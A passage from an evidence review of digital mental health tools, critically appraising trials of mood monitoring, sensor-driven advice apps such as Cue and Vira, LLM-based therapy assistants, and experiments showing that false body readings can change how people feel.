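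The other trials in the meta-analysis collected no passive data, but they also combined monitoring with other support, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Livewell came with coaching, and the website in the trial by Hunkeler and colleagues offered therapy modules and a care manager. In the trial by Aikens and colleagues, patients received advice on managing their symptoms along with the automated calls. Astill Wright and colleagues found no trial that compared basic mood monitoring alone with no monitoring. They excluded many other trials because the comparison groups also monitored their mood.

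Companion avoids part of the problem because patients did not have to rate their mood. But both patients and clinicians received its scores, so the trial cannot show whether either group needed to see them. Apps such as Cue add another component by turning the data into advice.

A trial of self-reported mood has already used a better design. *Current State and Future Directions of Technology-Based Ecological Momentary Assessment and Intervention*, a review, describes the trial, which divided 102 depressed patients into three groups. The first received usual care, the second also recorded their feelings on a device called PsyMate for six weeks, and the third did the same but discussed the results with someone in person every week. Depressive symptoms fell in both PsyMate groups at first, but the improvement lasted only in the group that had weekly discussions. The trial was too short to be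 included in the meta-analysis, which required three months of monitoring. Its results suggest that discussing the data matters more than the data itself, as clinicians who want sensors used only within treatment would expect.

### Two readings of no difference

The simplest explanation for the Copenhagen results is that monitoring has little or no effect on symptoms. The patients were already receiving treatment, many had mild symptoms, and a nurse can do only a limited amount in response to a warning. If this explanation is right, the hints of more depression and less mania in MONARCA I are chance findings, which are common when researchers divide a small trial into subgroups.

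The other possibility is that monitoring helps some people and harms others, or improves one kind of symptom while worsening another, so that neither effect shows in the average. The pattern in MONARCA I fits this explanation. A nurse who notices that a patient is sleeping less could prevent a manic episode, while a patient who enters "−2" every evening could become more depressed. Patients' accounts also fit, since some say monitoring helps them avoid relapse and others say it makes them feel worse. Astill Wright and colleagues suggest that it may be most harmful for people who can cope only by suppressing their symptoms. They also mention people with paranoia, and those whose partners might use the monitoring to control them.

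In principle, researchers could distinguish the two readings by comparing how widely outcomes vary. If monitoring affects people differently, outcomes should usually be more spread out in the monitored group than in the comparison group, even if the averages are the same. For example, if monitoring improved half of the patients by 0.3 standard deviations and worsened the other half by the same amount, the average effect would be zero, but the variance would rise from 1 to 1 + 0.3² = 1.09. To detect a rise that small reliably, a trial would need more than 4,000 people in each group, many times the size of all eight trials combined.

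It would be more practical to decide in advance who is likely to benefit and test that prediction, or to separate the components as the PsyMate researchers did. Astill Wright and colleagues recommend a trial in people who are currently well, with as little added therapy as possible and time to relapse as the main outcome. Until someone runs one, uncertainty about which reading is right also affects trials of other treatments. Researchers can safely use monitoring to measure mood in those trials if it has no effect on mood, but it could distort the results if it helps some people and harms others. Astill Wright and colleagues are inconsistent on this question. In their conclusion, they suggest that monitoring may be an appropriate outcome measure, but in their discussion they argue that people use active monitoring too differently for it to be a suitable primary outcome. They add that nobody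 has tested the effects of passive monitoring well enough to rely on it for that purpose either.

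## Trials of tools that turn sensor data into advice

Some tools use sensor data to advise people as well as monitor them. An early one was Mobilyze! (2011), which combined people's own ratings with data on phone use, movement, light and location. *Smartphone-Based Monitoring of Objective and Subjective Data in Affective Disorders*, a 2017 review by Dogan, Sander and colleagues, still listed it as a feasibility study. The only system in the review with a randomised trial was MONARCA, from Copenhagen. Researchers have since tested several others. In randomised trials, advice based on sensor data has had at most a small average effect on depression. Adding a human coach helped in one trial, but no trial has isolated what the sensors contribute.

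### Cue

Cue, the app that encourages regular daily routines, has had the most informative trial. Frank and colleagues studied 133 psychiatric outpatients at the University of Utah with a current or past mood or anxiety disorder. All continued their ordinary treatment, which included medication for 80%. For 16 weeks, 67 patients used the app Measure, which recorded data such as steps, location and screen use. It also asked them to rate their mood every day and complete the PHQ-8 every two weeks. The other 66 used Cue, which did the same but added personal suggestions and ten short lessons about daily routines.

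The researchers monitored both groups, so any difference between them should come from the lessons and suggestions. This also means the trial can't show whether monitoring itself helps or harms.

| Analysis of PHQ-8 scores | All 133 patients | 28 patients who began with a score of 15 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of improvement over 16 weeks (main outcome) | Cohen's *d* −0.10 (95% CI −0.45 to 0.24), p = 0.507 | Cohen's *d* −0.72 (95% CI −1.53 to 0.09), p = 0.059 |
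| Change from the start to week 16 | 1.5 points more improvement with Cue, p = 0.040 | 4.7 points more improvement with Cue, p = 0.009 |

Cohen's *d* is a standardised mean difference, and negative values favour Cue. The rate of improvement comes from a curve fitted to all nine questionnaires, and the second analysis compares each patient's first and last scores. Neither result for the main outcome was statistically significant. The 1.5-point advantage at week 16 is about a third of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval roughly 0.1 to 2.9 points).

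Even that advantage may be partly due to the groups' different starting scores, which averaged 11.5 in the Cue group and 10.5 in the other. People who score unusually high on one occasion tend to score closer to the average later, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If scores taken 16 weeks apart have a correlation of *r*, a group that starts *g* points higher should improve by about (1 − *r*) × *g* points more, even if the app has no effect. Frank and colleagues don't report *r*, but if it were 0.5, the one-point starting gap would account for about 0.5 points of the 1.5-point advantage. The remaining point would be well within the margin of error.

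The gap in starting scores was wider among the 28 more severely depressed patients, who averaged 18.6 with Cue and 16.3 without it. The same assumption would explain about 1.2 of the 4.7 points and leave 3.5, which would be a valuable improvement for someone with severe depression. But the margin of error is about 3.5 points either way, and the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory. They also describe Cue's effect as substantially larger than the average of 0.26 in four earlier trials of adding a smartphone app to standard treatment, but this compares Cue's most responsive subgroup with entire trials. Across all of Cue's patients, the effect on the rate of improvement was 0.10.

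Frank and colleagues had planned to use a different set of questionnaires, PROMIS, as the main outcome, but switched to the PHQ-8 because PROMIS scores hardly changed during the trial. PROMIS may have missed real changes, or the patients may not have changed much. The researchers disclose the switch and had collected the PHQ-8 from the start, but choosing an outcome after seeing how the scores changed makes a favourable result more likely. Some of the researchers also have ties to HealthRhythms, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

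Frank and a colleague wrote the suggestions, so the result is evidence of what two specialists can do with phone data, and the automated version needs its own trial. The researchers also don't report whether Cue's patients kept more regular hours, although the app collected data on their routines. If the patients whose mood improved most had also gained the most regularity, that would have supported the theory behind Cue. Without that analysis, the lessons or receiving personal messages could explain any benefit as well as more regular routines could.

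### Vira, with and without a coach

Vira, made by Ksana Health, uses sensor data in behavioural activation, a treatment in which people notice which activities improve their mood and plan more of them. The app records activity, sleep, movement between places and patterns in the user's language, and asks each day how much the user enjoyed the day before. After ten days, it starts sending up to two "insights" a week about behaviour that seems to go with better days, and helps the user turn each one into a plan.

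One example of the app's insights is "you seem to enjoy the days when you drive more". The user may like driving, or may drive more at weekends. Short records also produce misleading patterns. With ten days of data, a behaviour unrelated to enjoyment will still show a correlation stronger than 0.63, positive or negative, about one time in 20, and the app examines several behaviours. The insights are only partly passive, because the app needs the daily rating to find these patterns.

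Weiner, Crowley and colleagues (2024, *Engagement, Acceptability, and Effectiveness of the Self-Care and Coach-Supported Versions*) gave Vira to 73 Americans aged 18 to 25 who had depressive symptoms and were overweight or had an overweight parent. They randomly assigned 38 of them to have a coach as well. The five coaches had no professional mental health training. They held a text chat with each of these 38 participants about once a week, looked at the sensor data and mood ratings, and scheduled reminders about the participant's goals.

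After 12 weeks, PHQ-8 scores had fallen by 5.2 points in the coached group, from 14.8 to 9.6, and by 1.2 points in the app-only group. Anxiety scores fell by 4.9 points in the coached group and by 0.5 points in the app-only group. Both groups reported less stress, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

The result for the app alone is discouraging for anyone hoping to offer such tools cheaply to millions of people. A fall of 1.2 points could easily be due to chance. Weiner and colleagues recruited people because their scores were high, so some improvement was likely without any help. The coached group's larger gain is more convincing, but it comes from a small trial in which the researchers had to estimate the final scores of 17 people. Participants knew whether they had a coach and rated their own symptoms, so some may have reported more improvement because a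 coach had been kind to them every week. The lead investigators worked for Ksana Health and call for independent evaluations.

A second trial, reported in *A personal sensing technology enabled service versus a digital psychoeducation control* (Stiles-Shields, Reyes and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 130 primary care patients with depression or anxiety to either Vira with a lay coach or Mood Education, an app containing fixed educational material. Depression and anxiety improved in both groups, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.90 for depression and 0.49 for anxiety). The Vira group used their app more and reported a greater gain in physical functioning, one part of a quality-of-life questionnaire. Patients who used the app more or had more contact with their coach did not improve more.

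Both results can be right if coaching improves an app that does little by itself, but the app and coaching together work no better than reading good advice. Both groups in the second trial may also have improved anyway, which the trial can't rule out because it had no untreated group. The first trial may have overestimated the effect of coaching, as small trials often do when they find a significant difference. The second trial is better evidence about the value of the app and coaching together because it is larger and its comparison group did not use Vira.

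### What a coach adds without sensors

Adding coaches to apps that do not rely on sensor data has had mixed results. *IntelliCare*, a collection of small apps for depression and anxiety, has been tested in several trials. In one, Mohr and colleagues varied whether patients had a coach. According to the review *Human Support in App-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapies for Emotional Disorders*, coached patients downloaded more of the apps but did not use them more consistently. Weiner and colleagues add that symptoms improved with and without a coach, and that coaching led to greater improvement in anxiety but not in depression. Depression improved more among patients who received weekly recommendations about which app to try than among those left to browse.

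Those recommendations suggest that a regular, specific prompt may be useful even without data on the person's sleep or movement. A study by Currey and Torous, which Weiner and colleagues also describe, tested whether prompts based on people's data work better when they seem to come from a person. One group received an automated email signed by a research assistant, another received a similar suggestion from a bot called Marvin, and a third received no suggestion. The researchers detected no difference between the groups in activities completed, depression or anxiety.

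### Choosing which habit to change

A team at the University of California San Diego used each participant's data to choose what to coach them on. In Nan, Purpura and colleagues (2026), *Personalized machine learning guided intervention for optimizing lifestyle behaviors in depression*, 50 adults with mild to moderate depression wore a Samsung watch and answered questions about mood, sleep, diet, exercise and social contact up to four times a day. After 60 sets of answers, the researchers built a model for each person to find which habits best predicted their low mood. Two medical students with eight hours of training used each person's ten strongest predictors to choose sleep, exercise, diet or social connection as the target. They also considered what was practical, since someone who works shifts may be unable to change their sleep. The students coached each participant by video for about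 20 minutes a week for six weeks.

Among the 40 people who completed the programme, the average PHQ-9 score fell by 3.5 points, and clinicians' ratings of depression also improved. The UC San Diego news article *Machine Learning Personalizes Depression Treatment with the Help of Wearable Technology* reports that 55% of participants no longer had depression afterwards. Jyoti Mishra, the senior researcher, compares this with a remission rate of about 30% for most current treatments.

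That contrast is unfair because the study defined remission as a PHQ-9 score below 5 and admitted people with scores from 5 to 17, so a participant who began at 5 could count as in remission after improving by one point. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the programme's effect from improvement over time. UC San Diego says a larger, controlled study is needed.

Nan and colleagues found that participants' mood improved more when the habit they had targeted improved more, which is some evidence that choosing the right habit matters. But people whose mood lifts for another reason may also start to sleep better or see more friends. Simple decision rules and a language model could match the coaches' choice of target with up to 95% accuracy. Automating the choice would make the programme cheaper to run, but the match shows only that software can copy the coaches, who may not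 have chosen well. Researchers could test the choice itself by giving everyone the same amount of coaching and having half of them work on a habit picked at random.

Most of the information in these models came from participants' answers. The watch supplied heart rate and walking measures, while participants reported their diet, sleep and social contact. A version without the watch might have picked the same target for many of them.

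### Warnings about an irregular daily rhythm

The most dramatic results come from a South Korean app called Circadian Rhythm for Mood, which is based on a theory similar to Cue's. In *Effectiveness of a Smartphone App With a Wearable Activity Tracker*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2020) followed patients with depression or bipolar disorder for a year. All the patients wore a Fitbit, recorded their mood daily and took their usual medication. Some also had the app, which showed them a prediction of their mood for the next three days and scores for their heart rhythm, activity, sleep and light exposure.

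The activity score shows how the app turns behaviour into a number. The software converts steps during the day and steps during bedtime to scales from 0 to 100. It then calculates

activity score = 0.5 × (100 − bedtime steps) + 0.5 × (daytime steps)

A patient with 60 for daytime steps and 20 for bedtime steps would score 70. The researchers chose the weights in these formulas by judgement. When the average of the four scores fell below 50, or stayed below 60 for two days in a row, the patient received a text message saying that their life rhythm had recently been irregular.

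Patients with the app had 66% fewer mood episodes than those without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, the reduction was 97%, and total time in episodes was 99% shorter. If these figures reflected the app's true effect, it would prevent relapse far better than any established treatment.

That is very unlikely, because Cho and colleagues did not assign patients at random. They recruited 14 for the app group, while the 59 in the comparison group came from an existing study of early-onset mood disorders. After excluding patients who wore the Fitbit less than 60% of the time, they analysed ten patients with the app and 33 without it. The average age was 35 in the app group and 23 in the comparison group, with little overlap. Eight of the ten app patients had bipolar I disorder, the type with full manic episodes, compared with 12 of the 33 others.

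The researchers used a statistical model to adjust for ten characteristics, but no model can do this reliably with so few patients. If the two groups barely overlap in age, for example, the estimate of how a 35-year-old would have fared without the app has to come from the records of people in their early twenties. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted number of episodes runs from almost none to 38% of the comparison group's rate, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The intervals for time spent in episodes look much more precise, probably because the model counted each day of an episode as a separate event, although a month-long episode is only one relapse. Two of the researchers also confirmed the episodes themselves.

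The study's behavioural results are more useful. The software recorded when patients in the comparison group would have received a warning, but did not send it. Daytime steps and light exposure rose more after real warnings than after unsent ones, while sleep did not differ significantly. This suggests that some patients acted on the warnings, but the groups differed in so many ways that the warnings may not be the reason. Sending or withholding each warning at random would give a much clearer answer, and the software already records the data such a trial would need. A 2025 review, *Harnessing digital health interventions to address the heterogeneity of depression*, lists another registered trial of the app.

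### Sensors and language models

Newer systems use a language model to write the advice. The evidence on these systems is mostly about how people rate the conversation, with little about their mood.

MindScape, an app from Dartmouth College, combines a language model with behavioural sensing to personalise a journal (Nepal, Pillai and Campbell, *MindScape Study*, 2024). The user still does the writing, so a trial would have to separate the effect of the sensors from that of journaling, which people can do with a notebook. In *Wearable Meets LLM for Stress Management* (2025), two researchers tried chatbots prompted by their own wearables for 22 days and kept diaries about it. This kind of study can suggest improvements to the design but can't show whether other people would benefit.

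In *Emotion-Aware Digital Twin for a Large Language Model-Based Personalized Therapy Solution*, Al Ghoul (2026) compared four versions of UbiMyTherapist, the Ottawa group's assistant meant to act before the user asks. The first was GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, with no special instructions. The second was told to behave like a therapist. The third could also look up passages in a textbook of cognitive behavioural therapy. The full version also had the user's medical history and a record of their recent emotional states.

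Twenty-four volunteers tried all four versions while playing an invented person: a student before exams, someone grieving for a friend, or someone with borderline personality disorder. Five psychotherapists and counsellors then rated a sample of the conversations. Both groups gave ratings from 1 to 5.

| Version | Volunteers: felt like therapy | Volunteers: would recommend it | Professionals: overall quality |
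|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.25 | 1.20 | 2.68 |
| With therapist instructions | 3.38 | 2.83 | 3.82 |
| With instructions and textbook | 3.92 | 3.46 | 3.66 |
| Full version | 4.50 | 4.30 | 4.02 |

The study did not measure whether the conversations improved anyone's mood, and such a measurement would have meant little because the volunteers were acting. The emotional records were also invented to fit each story, not collected by a watch. According to Popa's report, the study covered only conversations the user starts, so the feature that distinguishes UbiMyTherapist from other chatbots, starting conversations itself, remains untested.

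Alghoul nevertheless said in the University of Ottawa announcement that the results confirmed that "integrating real-time emotional context makes a real difference". The comparison can't show that, because the full version added medical history and emotional records at the same time. The volunteers' preference could be due entirely to the assistant knowing about the friend who had died. The order of testing may also have favoured the full version, which two-thirds of the volunteers tried last, just before filling in their ratings, and nobody tried first. The professionals saw a much smaller advantage, of 0.2 points over the version that only had instructions.

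The professionals also disagreed about whether watch data would be useful in therapy. Some thought it could help clients notice what sets off their stress between sessions. Others worried that clients would feel measured, or that noisy readings would distract from what the client wanted to discuss.

### What the sensors add

The four trials and studies with a comparison group differ in what they kept the same for all participants, which determines what each can show.

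| Study | What both groups received | What only one group received |
|---|---|---|
| Frank and colleagues (Cue) | Usual treatment, phone sensing, mood ratings | Lessons and personal suggestions |
| Weiner and colleagues (Vira) | Phone sensing, mood ratings, insights | Coach and reminders |
| Stiles-Shields and colleagues (Vira) | An app to use | Phone sensing, insights and coach, instead of educational material |
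| Cho and colleagues | Usual treatment, Fitbit, mood ratings | Predictions, scores and warnings |

In three of the four trials, both groups had sensors, so the results can't show what sensing adds. In the fourth, participants received sensors and a coach together, so the effects can't be separated. As with the Danish trials, researchers would have to give both groups the same support and use sensor data in only one. For an automated app, they could send some users suggestions based on their own data and others suggestions based on a stranger's. If both worked equally well, the benefit would come from receiving sensible advice, and the sensors would be unnecessary.

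Such a trial would have to be large, because the extra benefit is probably small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would need about 390 people in each group, whereas Weiner and colleagues had 73 in total.

Sensors can also make advice worse when the data are wrong. Kim, Bein and colleagues (2026), in *Smartphone-Based Passive Sensing of Activity Levels and Behavioral Activation During Psychosocial Interventions*, recorded steps and time away from home in older adults receiving treatment for depression in three trials. An algorithm judged that on about half of the days with phone data, participants had not used or carried the phone enough for the figures to be reliable. The researchers could later replace the data from those days with estimates, but an app that sends advice the same day has to interpret a low step count immediately. If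 it misreads a phone left at home as a day spent in bed, it may tell someone who has just taken a long walk to get out more.

Kim and colleagues found that therapy patients with higher step counts late in treatment tended to have greater gains in self-reported activity and engagement. They call this finding preliminary and recommend sensing as a complement to clinical questionnaires. Step counts might help a coach check whether someone followed last week's plan, though they don't measure how the person feels.

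### Trials now under way

The largest current trial is MENTINA, which aims to include 660 people in Copenhagen, Frankfurt and Barcelona. Participants must have depressive symptoms, with a PHQ-9 score above 8, or a current or past depressive episode. One group uses an app to track their mood, sleep and activity, and the app uses fixed rules to give feedback based on these entries and the phone's sensor data. The other group has an app that only collects questionnaires and sensor data. The main outcome is the PHQ-9 score over a year, and the researchers expect to finish in May 2027.

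If the 660 people are split evenly between the groups and all complete the trial, the margin of error on a standardised mean difference will be about ±0.15. That is precise enough to detect a small benefit, which none of the finished trials could do reliably. MENTINA won't show whether the sensor data contributes to any benefit, because the group with feedback also monitors its own mood and gets a library of advice. Both groups' phones record sensor data, as in Cue's trial. The researchers list paying more attention to one's own illness, and possibly worse symptoms, as potential side effects.

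A Dartmouth team is studying whether an app called Mood Triggers helps prevent depression from returning. It planned to begin in January 2026 by collecting phone data from 120 people who had recovered from depression after treatment in primary care, and to use that data to calibrate a warning system. It will then randomly assign another 200 recovered patients to use the app or receive usual care for six months. Depression will count as having returned if a patient scores 10 or more on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire given monthly. The team expects to finish in November 2029.

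The trial calibrates the system on one set of patients and tests it on another, which avoids the weakness that has undermined many prediction models. It also enrols people who are currently well, who Astill Wright and colleagues think are most likely to benefit from monitoring. But it may be too small to detect a benefit of realistic size. If depression returned in 40% of the usual care group, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 14 percentage points either way.

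*Harnessing digital health interventions to address the heterogeneity of depression* describes a third trial, mHELP, in students. For ten weeks, the treatment group uses a watch and a phone app that detects stress and offers breathing exercises, journalling and other activities. They also have two video sessions with a clinician. The comparison group is only monitored, so any benefit could come from the clinician, the exercises or the timing of the prompts. A further trial would have to offer the same exercises at random times to show whether detecting stress helps.

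## What being told your mood does to your mood

Stark and Hoey warn that a mood reading can also act as a suggestion, so a wrong reading can become partly true. Suppose, as an invented example, that a woman would rate her stress at 30 out of 100, but her watch shows 80 and she moves her rating three-tenths of the way towards it, to 30 + 0.3 × (80 − 30) = 45. The gap between her rating and the watch's has shrunk from 50 points to 35, although the sensor is no more accurate. A company that shows the score before asking for a rating will therefore overstate how well its device matches what people feel.

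Experiments in which researchers gave people false mood readings show fairly clearly that a reading can change how people rate their feelings. It is less clear how long the effect lasts and whether it harms ordinary users.

### The same signal with different meanings

Wild, Clark and colleagues (2008), in *Perception of arousal in social anxiety*, asked 72 London students to talk to a stranger for eight minutes while wearing a small vibrating box on the chest. Half of the students worried unusually much about what other people thought of them, and half worried unusually little. The box vibrated nine times, at the same moments for everyone. Beforehand, the researchers told some students that a vibration meant their pulse and general arousal had risen, and others that it meant they had fallen. They told the rest that the box was a prototype for a different experiment and that its vibrations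 meant nothing.

| What students thought the vibrations meant | Anxiety, worried students (0 to 8) | Anxiety, unworried students (0 to 8) | Poor impression, worried students | Poor impression, unworried students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal rising | 6.0 | 2.7 | 44.5 | 32.3 |
| Nothing | 4.5 | 1.6 | 41.7 | 30.6 |
| Arousal falling | 3.0 | 1.4 | 35.9 | 24.0 |

The students rated their own anxiety. An assessor watched videos of the conversations and rated the impression each student made, without knowing what the student believed about their arousal. Students who thought their arousal was rising felt more anxious than the others and thought they had come across worse. Students who thought it was falling were not reliably less anxious than those given meaningless vibrations, but they made a better impression on both the assessor and the stranger.

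Observers who didn't know what the students believed noticed a difference in their behaviour, so the result can't be explained only by students reporting more anxiety to please the researchers. However, the researchers replaced ten students who did not believe the vibrations reflected their bodies, so the result applies only to people who trust the device.

False information about the body may change how people feel without changing the body itself. Wild and colleagues describe an earlier study by Papageorgiou and Wells in which socially anxious people were told before a conversation that their heart rate had gone up. They became more anxious, but their heart rate did not change.

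Hollis and colleagues (2018), in *On Being Told How We Feel*, ran an experiment closer to a commercial mood tracker. They gave 64 people feedback on their skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Some were told the data showed they were "alert and engaged", some were told it showed they were "stressed", and some were given no description. The description influenced how participants judged their own emotions. As with heart rate, either label could fit the same signal. A company with an accurate sensor could therefore shift its users' feelings just by choosing which label to show.

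### Trusting the device over oneself

Participants in that experiment described ways of checking whether the system was right but deferred to it anyway. Some overrode their own judgement because they thought the system had information about their emotions that they lacked. Hollis and colleagues also surveyed 188 people and found strong interest in automatic stress and emotion tracking. Many expected the tracking to measure their emotional experience objectively, but stress scores are only weakly linked to reported stress.

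In an experiment at an Italian art museum, reported in *The impact of wearing a heart rate monitoring wristband* (Vasta, Andrao and colleagues, 2025), researchers gave a wristband to 31 of 70 visitors. Afterwards, they told each wearer that their heart had beaten slowest in one room and that its paintings had calmed them most. The researchers had chosen the room regardless of anyone's heart rate. Of the 29 wearers who could place the room, 22 (76%) agreed that the description fitted them. Visitors without a wristband were told that people usually felt calmest in that room, and only 15 of 37 (41%) related to that. Some people probably did find the room calming, but the difference suggests that people more readily accept a description of their mood when they believe it comes from measuring their own body.

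The wristband may also have affected the visit. Wearers rated the exhibition as more beautiful and more relaxing than other visitors did, and they did so before hearing anything about their heart rate. The researchers acknowledge that the novelty of the gadget could explain this. The overall difference in pleasant emotions was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043) among the 52 people who completed both rounds of questions.

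*The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), a study of smartwatch users, found that they trusted themselves over the watch when they were certain how they felt. Readings that suggested they were doing worse than they felt still sometimes worried them. Some users felt better after a favourable reading, while a few felt that it dismissed their distress. The sample was small, but if certainty matters, the people whom supporters of wide monitoring most want to reach may be the least able to recognise a wrong reading, because they may be unsure how they feel.

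### Five weeks of wrong step counts

A reading that someone sees every day might have a larger effect than one seen once in a laboratory, or people might learn to ignore it. Zahrt, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets*, tested this with step counts. They gave 162 adults an Apple Watch for five weeks and showed no count in the first week. For the other four weeks, 41 people saw their true count, 40 saw it cut by 40%, and 40 saw it raised by 40%. The remaining 41 saw their true count and also watched short videos about how beliefs about exercise can affect health.

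A participant in the group with lowered counts who walked 7,000 steps would have seen 4,200. This group averaged about 7,000 steps a day both before and after the false counts began, so any effect on their health probably came from the counts they saw and not from a change in walking.

| Measure | Change with true counts | Change with lowered counts | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
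| Mental health (1 to 5, higher is better) | +0.15 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Self-esteem (1 to 5) | +0.10 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| Frequency of negative feelings (1 to 5) | −0.07 | +0.04 | 0.07 |
| Resting heart rate (beats a minute) | +0.8 | +3.9 | 0.049 |
| Average blood pressure (mmHg) | −2.4 | +1.7 | 0.048 |

The difference in mental health is small, at about 0.3 standard deviations. Most of it came from improvement among people with true counts, while the mental health of those with lowered counts hardly changed. The lowered counts may therefore have prevented an improvement more than they caused harm. Even the benefit of true counts is uncertain, because the researchers compared people with their own first week. Nobody went the full five weeks without a count, so taking part in a study could explain some of the improvement. People with true counts also reported slightly more difficulty with everyday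 tasks.

Zahrt and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests. They compared true and lowered counts on 17 outcomes. Six differences had a p-value below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about one, and all six outcomes were worse with lowered counts. But related outcomes tend to move together, so a chance difference between the groups could have produced several of these results. None of the six would pass a strict correction (a p-value below about 0.003).

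Inflated step counts had little effect. The researchers suggest that 7,000 and 9,800 steps may seem similar because both fall short of the familiar target of 10,000, while 4,200 seems low. Wild and colleagues likewise found that false bad news affected students' anxiety more clearly than false good news did. If this pattern holds for stress scores, a watch that reads too high as often as too low could still leave its wearers slightly more worried.

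It is hard to predict how the effect seen with step counts would carry over to mood readings. People experience their moods directly, which might help them resist a wrong score. But they can't check a stress score the way they can check a step count, by counting their steps.

### Studies that found little effect

Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, asked self-described healthy sleepers to keep a sleep diary for a week. They then emailed each person an invented sleep score, either 92 out of 100 with a smiling face or 22 with an unhappy one. Over the following week, people given the low score had no more racing thoughts at bedtime, slept no worse and felt no more anxious than those given the high one.

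The researchers note that participants saw the score only once, while a wearable shows a new one every morning. The analysis also covered only 46 people, so it could reliably detect only a large difference, of roughly 0.8 standard deviations. Robson and colleagues describe a study with a different result, in which Gavriloff and colleagues gave people with insomnia false feedback from a device. Those given bad feedback reported more sleepiness, more fatigue and worse daytime functioning than those given good feedback. People with insomnia may be more affected by bad feedback than good sleepers are because it confirms their existing fears.

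*Exploring the Impact of Wearable Devices on Perceived Stress and Health Anxiety* (Ropers, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, also found no harm from stress readings. For two weeks, 70 people rated their stress on their phones four times a day. They wore a device with stress feedback in one week and not in the other. Neither stress nor health anxiety differed significantly between the two weeks. This is the most direct test of the product people buy, but it was short and involved healthy people. Its feedback may also have been mostly reassuring, since more than half of the Garmin watch's readings in the Dutch student study described earlier fell in its "resting" band.

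### Real readings as part of a programme

*Mindfulness-based stress reduction training supplemented with physiological signals from smartwatch improves mindfulness* (Sumińska and Rynkiewicz, 2025) describes a trial that assigned 72 stressed but otherwise healthy adults to mindfulness training, the same training with a Garmin watch, or no training. People with the watch received alerts when their stress score was high and copied its figures into a diary twice a day. After eight weeks, 63 people completed the final questionnaires.

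| Average fall in score | Training and watch | Training only | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Anxiety | 3.2 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Depression | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

Stress fell significantly in both training groups. Anxiety fell significantly only in the training group without the watch, and the researchers conclude that wearing the watch weakened the effect of the training. Their figures don't support this, because anxiety fell by almost the same amount in both groups and the significant result was only just below the threshold (p = 0.049). Depression did not fall significantly in any group, which is unsurprising because the trial excluded people with depression. The trial gives little reason to think that the watch helped or harmed. It was also not fully randomised, since some people who could not attend the training joined the group that received none.

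Biofeedback means showing people a signal from their own body while they practise changing it. *Evaluating a brief smartphone-based stress management intervention with heart rate biofeedback* (2025) describes a trial in which 166 people received a stress app with heart rate feedback, the same app without it, or a place on a waiting list. Stress fell more with the feedback version than on the waiting list, and the advantage lasted at least a month. The version without feedback did not differ significantly from either of the others, so the trial can't show how much the feedback added.

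Recent AI systems describe such readings in conversation. In the field study *MEM-STRESS* (2026), people talked to a stress management chatbot over 13 sessions, and for some of them the chatbot also used data from a ring. Both groups rated the system as good on average, and about 42% of each rated it excellent. One person with a ring liked that the chatbot "was scanning physical state" as well as reading text. Body data might therefore make a chatbot seem authoritative, but usability ratings don't measure whether its readings changed anyone's mood.

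*Feasibility and Preliminary Effects of AI-Generated Personalized Sleep Feedback* (2026) describes a pilot trial in which female high school footballers received AI-written feedback each morning, based on the previous night's wearable data. Their sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed spent asleep, improved more than the comparison group's. The researchers did not measure whether the players followed the advice or just paid more attention to sleep. To learn what happens when an AI system names the wrong emotion, researchers would have to repeat Hollis and colleagues' experiment with a chatbot's description in place of a label.

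### Who worries about their scores

Most people who use sleep trackers do not report that the devices distress them. Dion, Porteous and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep, Health Care–Seeking Behaviors, and Perceptions*, surveyed 1,200 Canadians in 2021, of whom 231 had used a wearable to monitor their sleep. Nearly 45% of these users thought it had improved their stress levels, and about 4.5%, or ten people, reported a negative effect. The answer options favoured positive answers, with three grades of positive effect and only one of negative. If 4.5% of Oura's five million members had the same experience as those ten people, that would be about 225,000 people.

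The survey also found that sleep time fell more steeply with anxiety among users than among other people. Trackers might make anxious people sleep worse, or anxious people who sleep badly might be more likely to buy a tracker. Users were more likely to have a sleep or mental disorder, and a single survey can't separate these explanations. In *Night Watch* (2026), a survey of 103 older adults who tracked their sleep, 54% disagreed that tracking caused them stress or anxiety, and the rest were neutral or agreed.

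*The More You Give the Wearable, the More It Gives You* (Ibrahim, Beaumont and Strohacker, 2026) reports interviews with 17 regular exercisers who used a Whoop band or an Oura ring. Many liked having a score that confirmed how they already felt. But one man who checked his recovery score first thing every morning "started creating anxiety around that score", until he began to put off looking at it. A woman felt she had failed if her score was below 80. Another user said that people could feel guilty about wasting a good score by not training hard enough. The researchers recruited only people who had used their device for at least three months, on at least four days a week, so the interviews leave out anyone who had given up because of the scores.

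Sleep specialists call an unhealthy pursuit of perfect sleep scores "orthosomnia". Dion and colleagues explain that it can lead people to spend too long awake in bed, which may worsen insomnia. Heart patients may face a similar problem. *Bridging the Regulatory Divide* (2025) cites research that linked wearables to greater preoccupation with symptoms and more health anxiety among cardiology patients, although worried patients may also be keener to wear them.

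One explanation is that attention to the body and anxiety increase each other, as researchers writing for Scroll.in (2026) report from their own study during the Covid pandemic. An article republished by News Arena India (2026) suggests that the harm may be greatest in people prone to anxiety and in those with eating disorders. The contrast between good sleepers and people with insomnia fits this idea, but Wild and colleagues' experiment does not. Falsely telling students that their arousal was rising increased anxiety about as much in unworried students as in worried ones, although the worried students ended up far more anxious because they started from a higher level.

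The loop could also help explain why depressive symptoms tended to be worse among monitored patients in the Copenhagen trials, though the daily mood ratings may have been the cause instead.

### Calming people with false readings

If false bad news can make people anxious, false good news might calm them. In 2016, Jean Costa, Tanzeem Choudhury and colleagues presented EmotionCheck, a wearable device that helps regulate anxiety by making wearers think their heartbeat is slow. The students who believed their arousal was falling made a better impression, which gives this approach some support, but their anxiety was not reliably lower than with meaningless vibrations.

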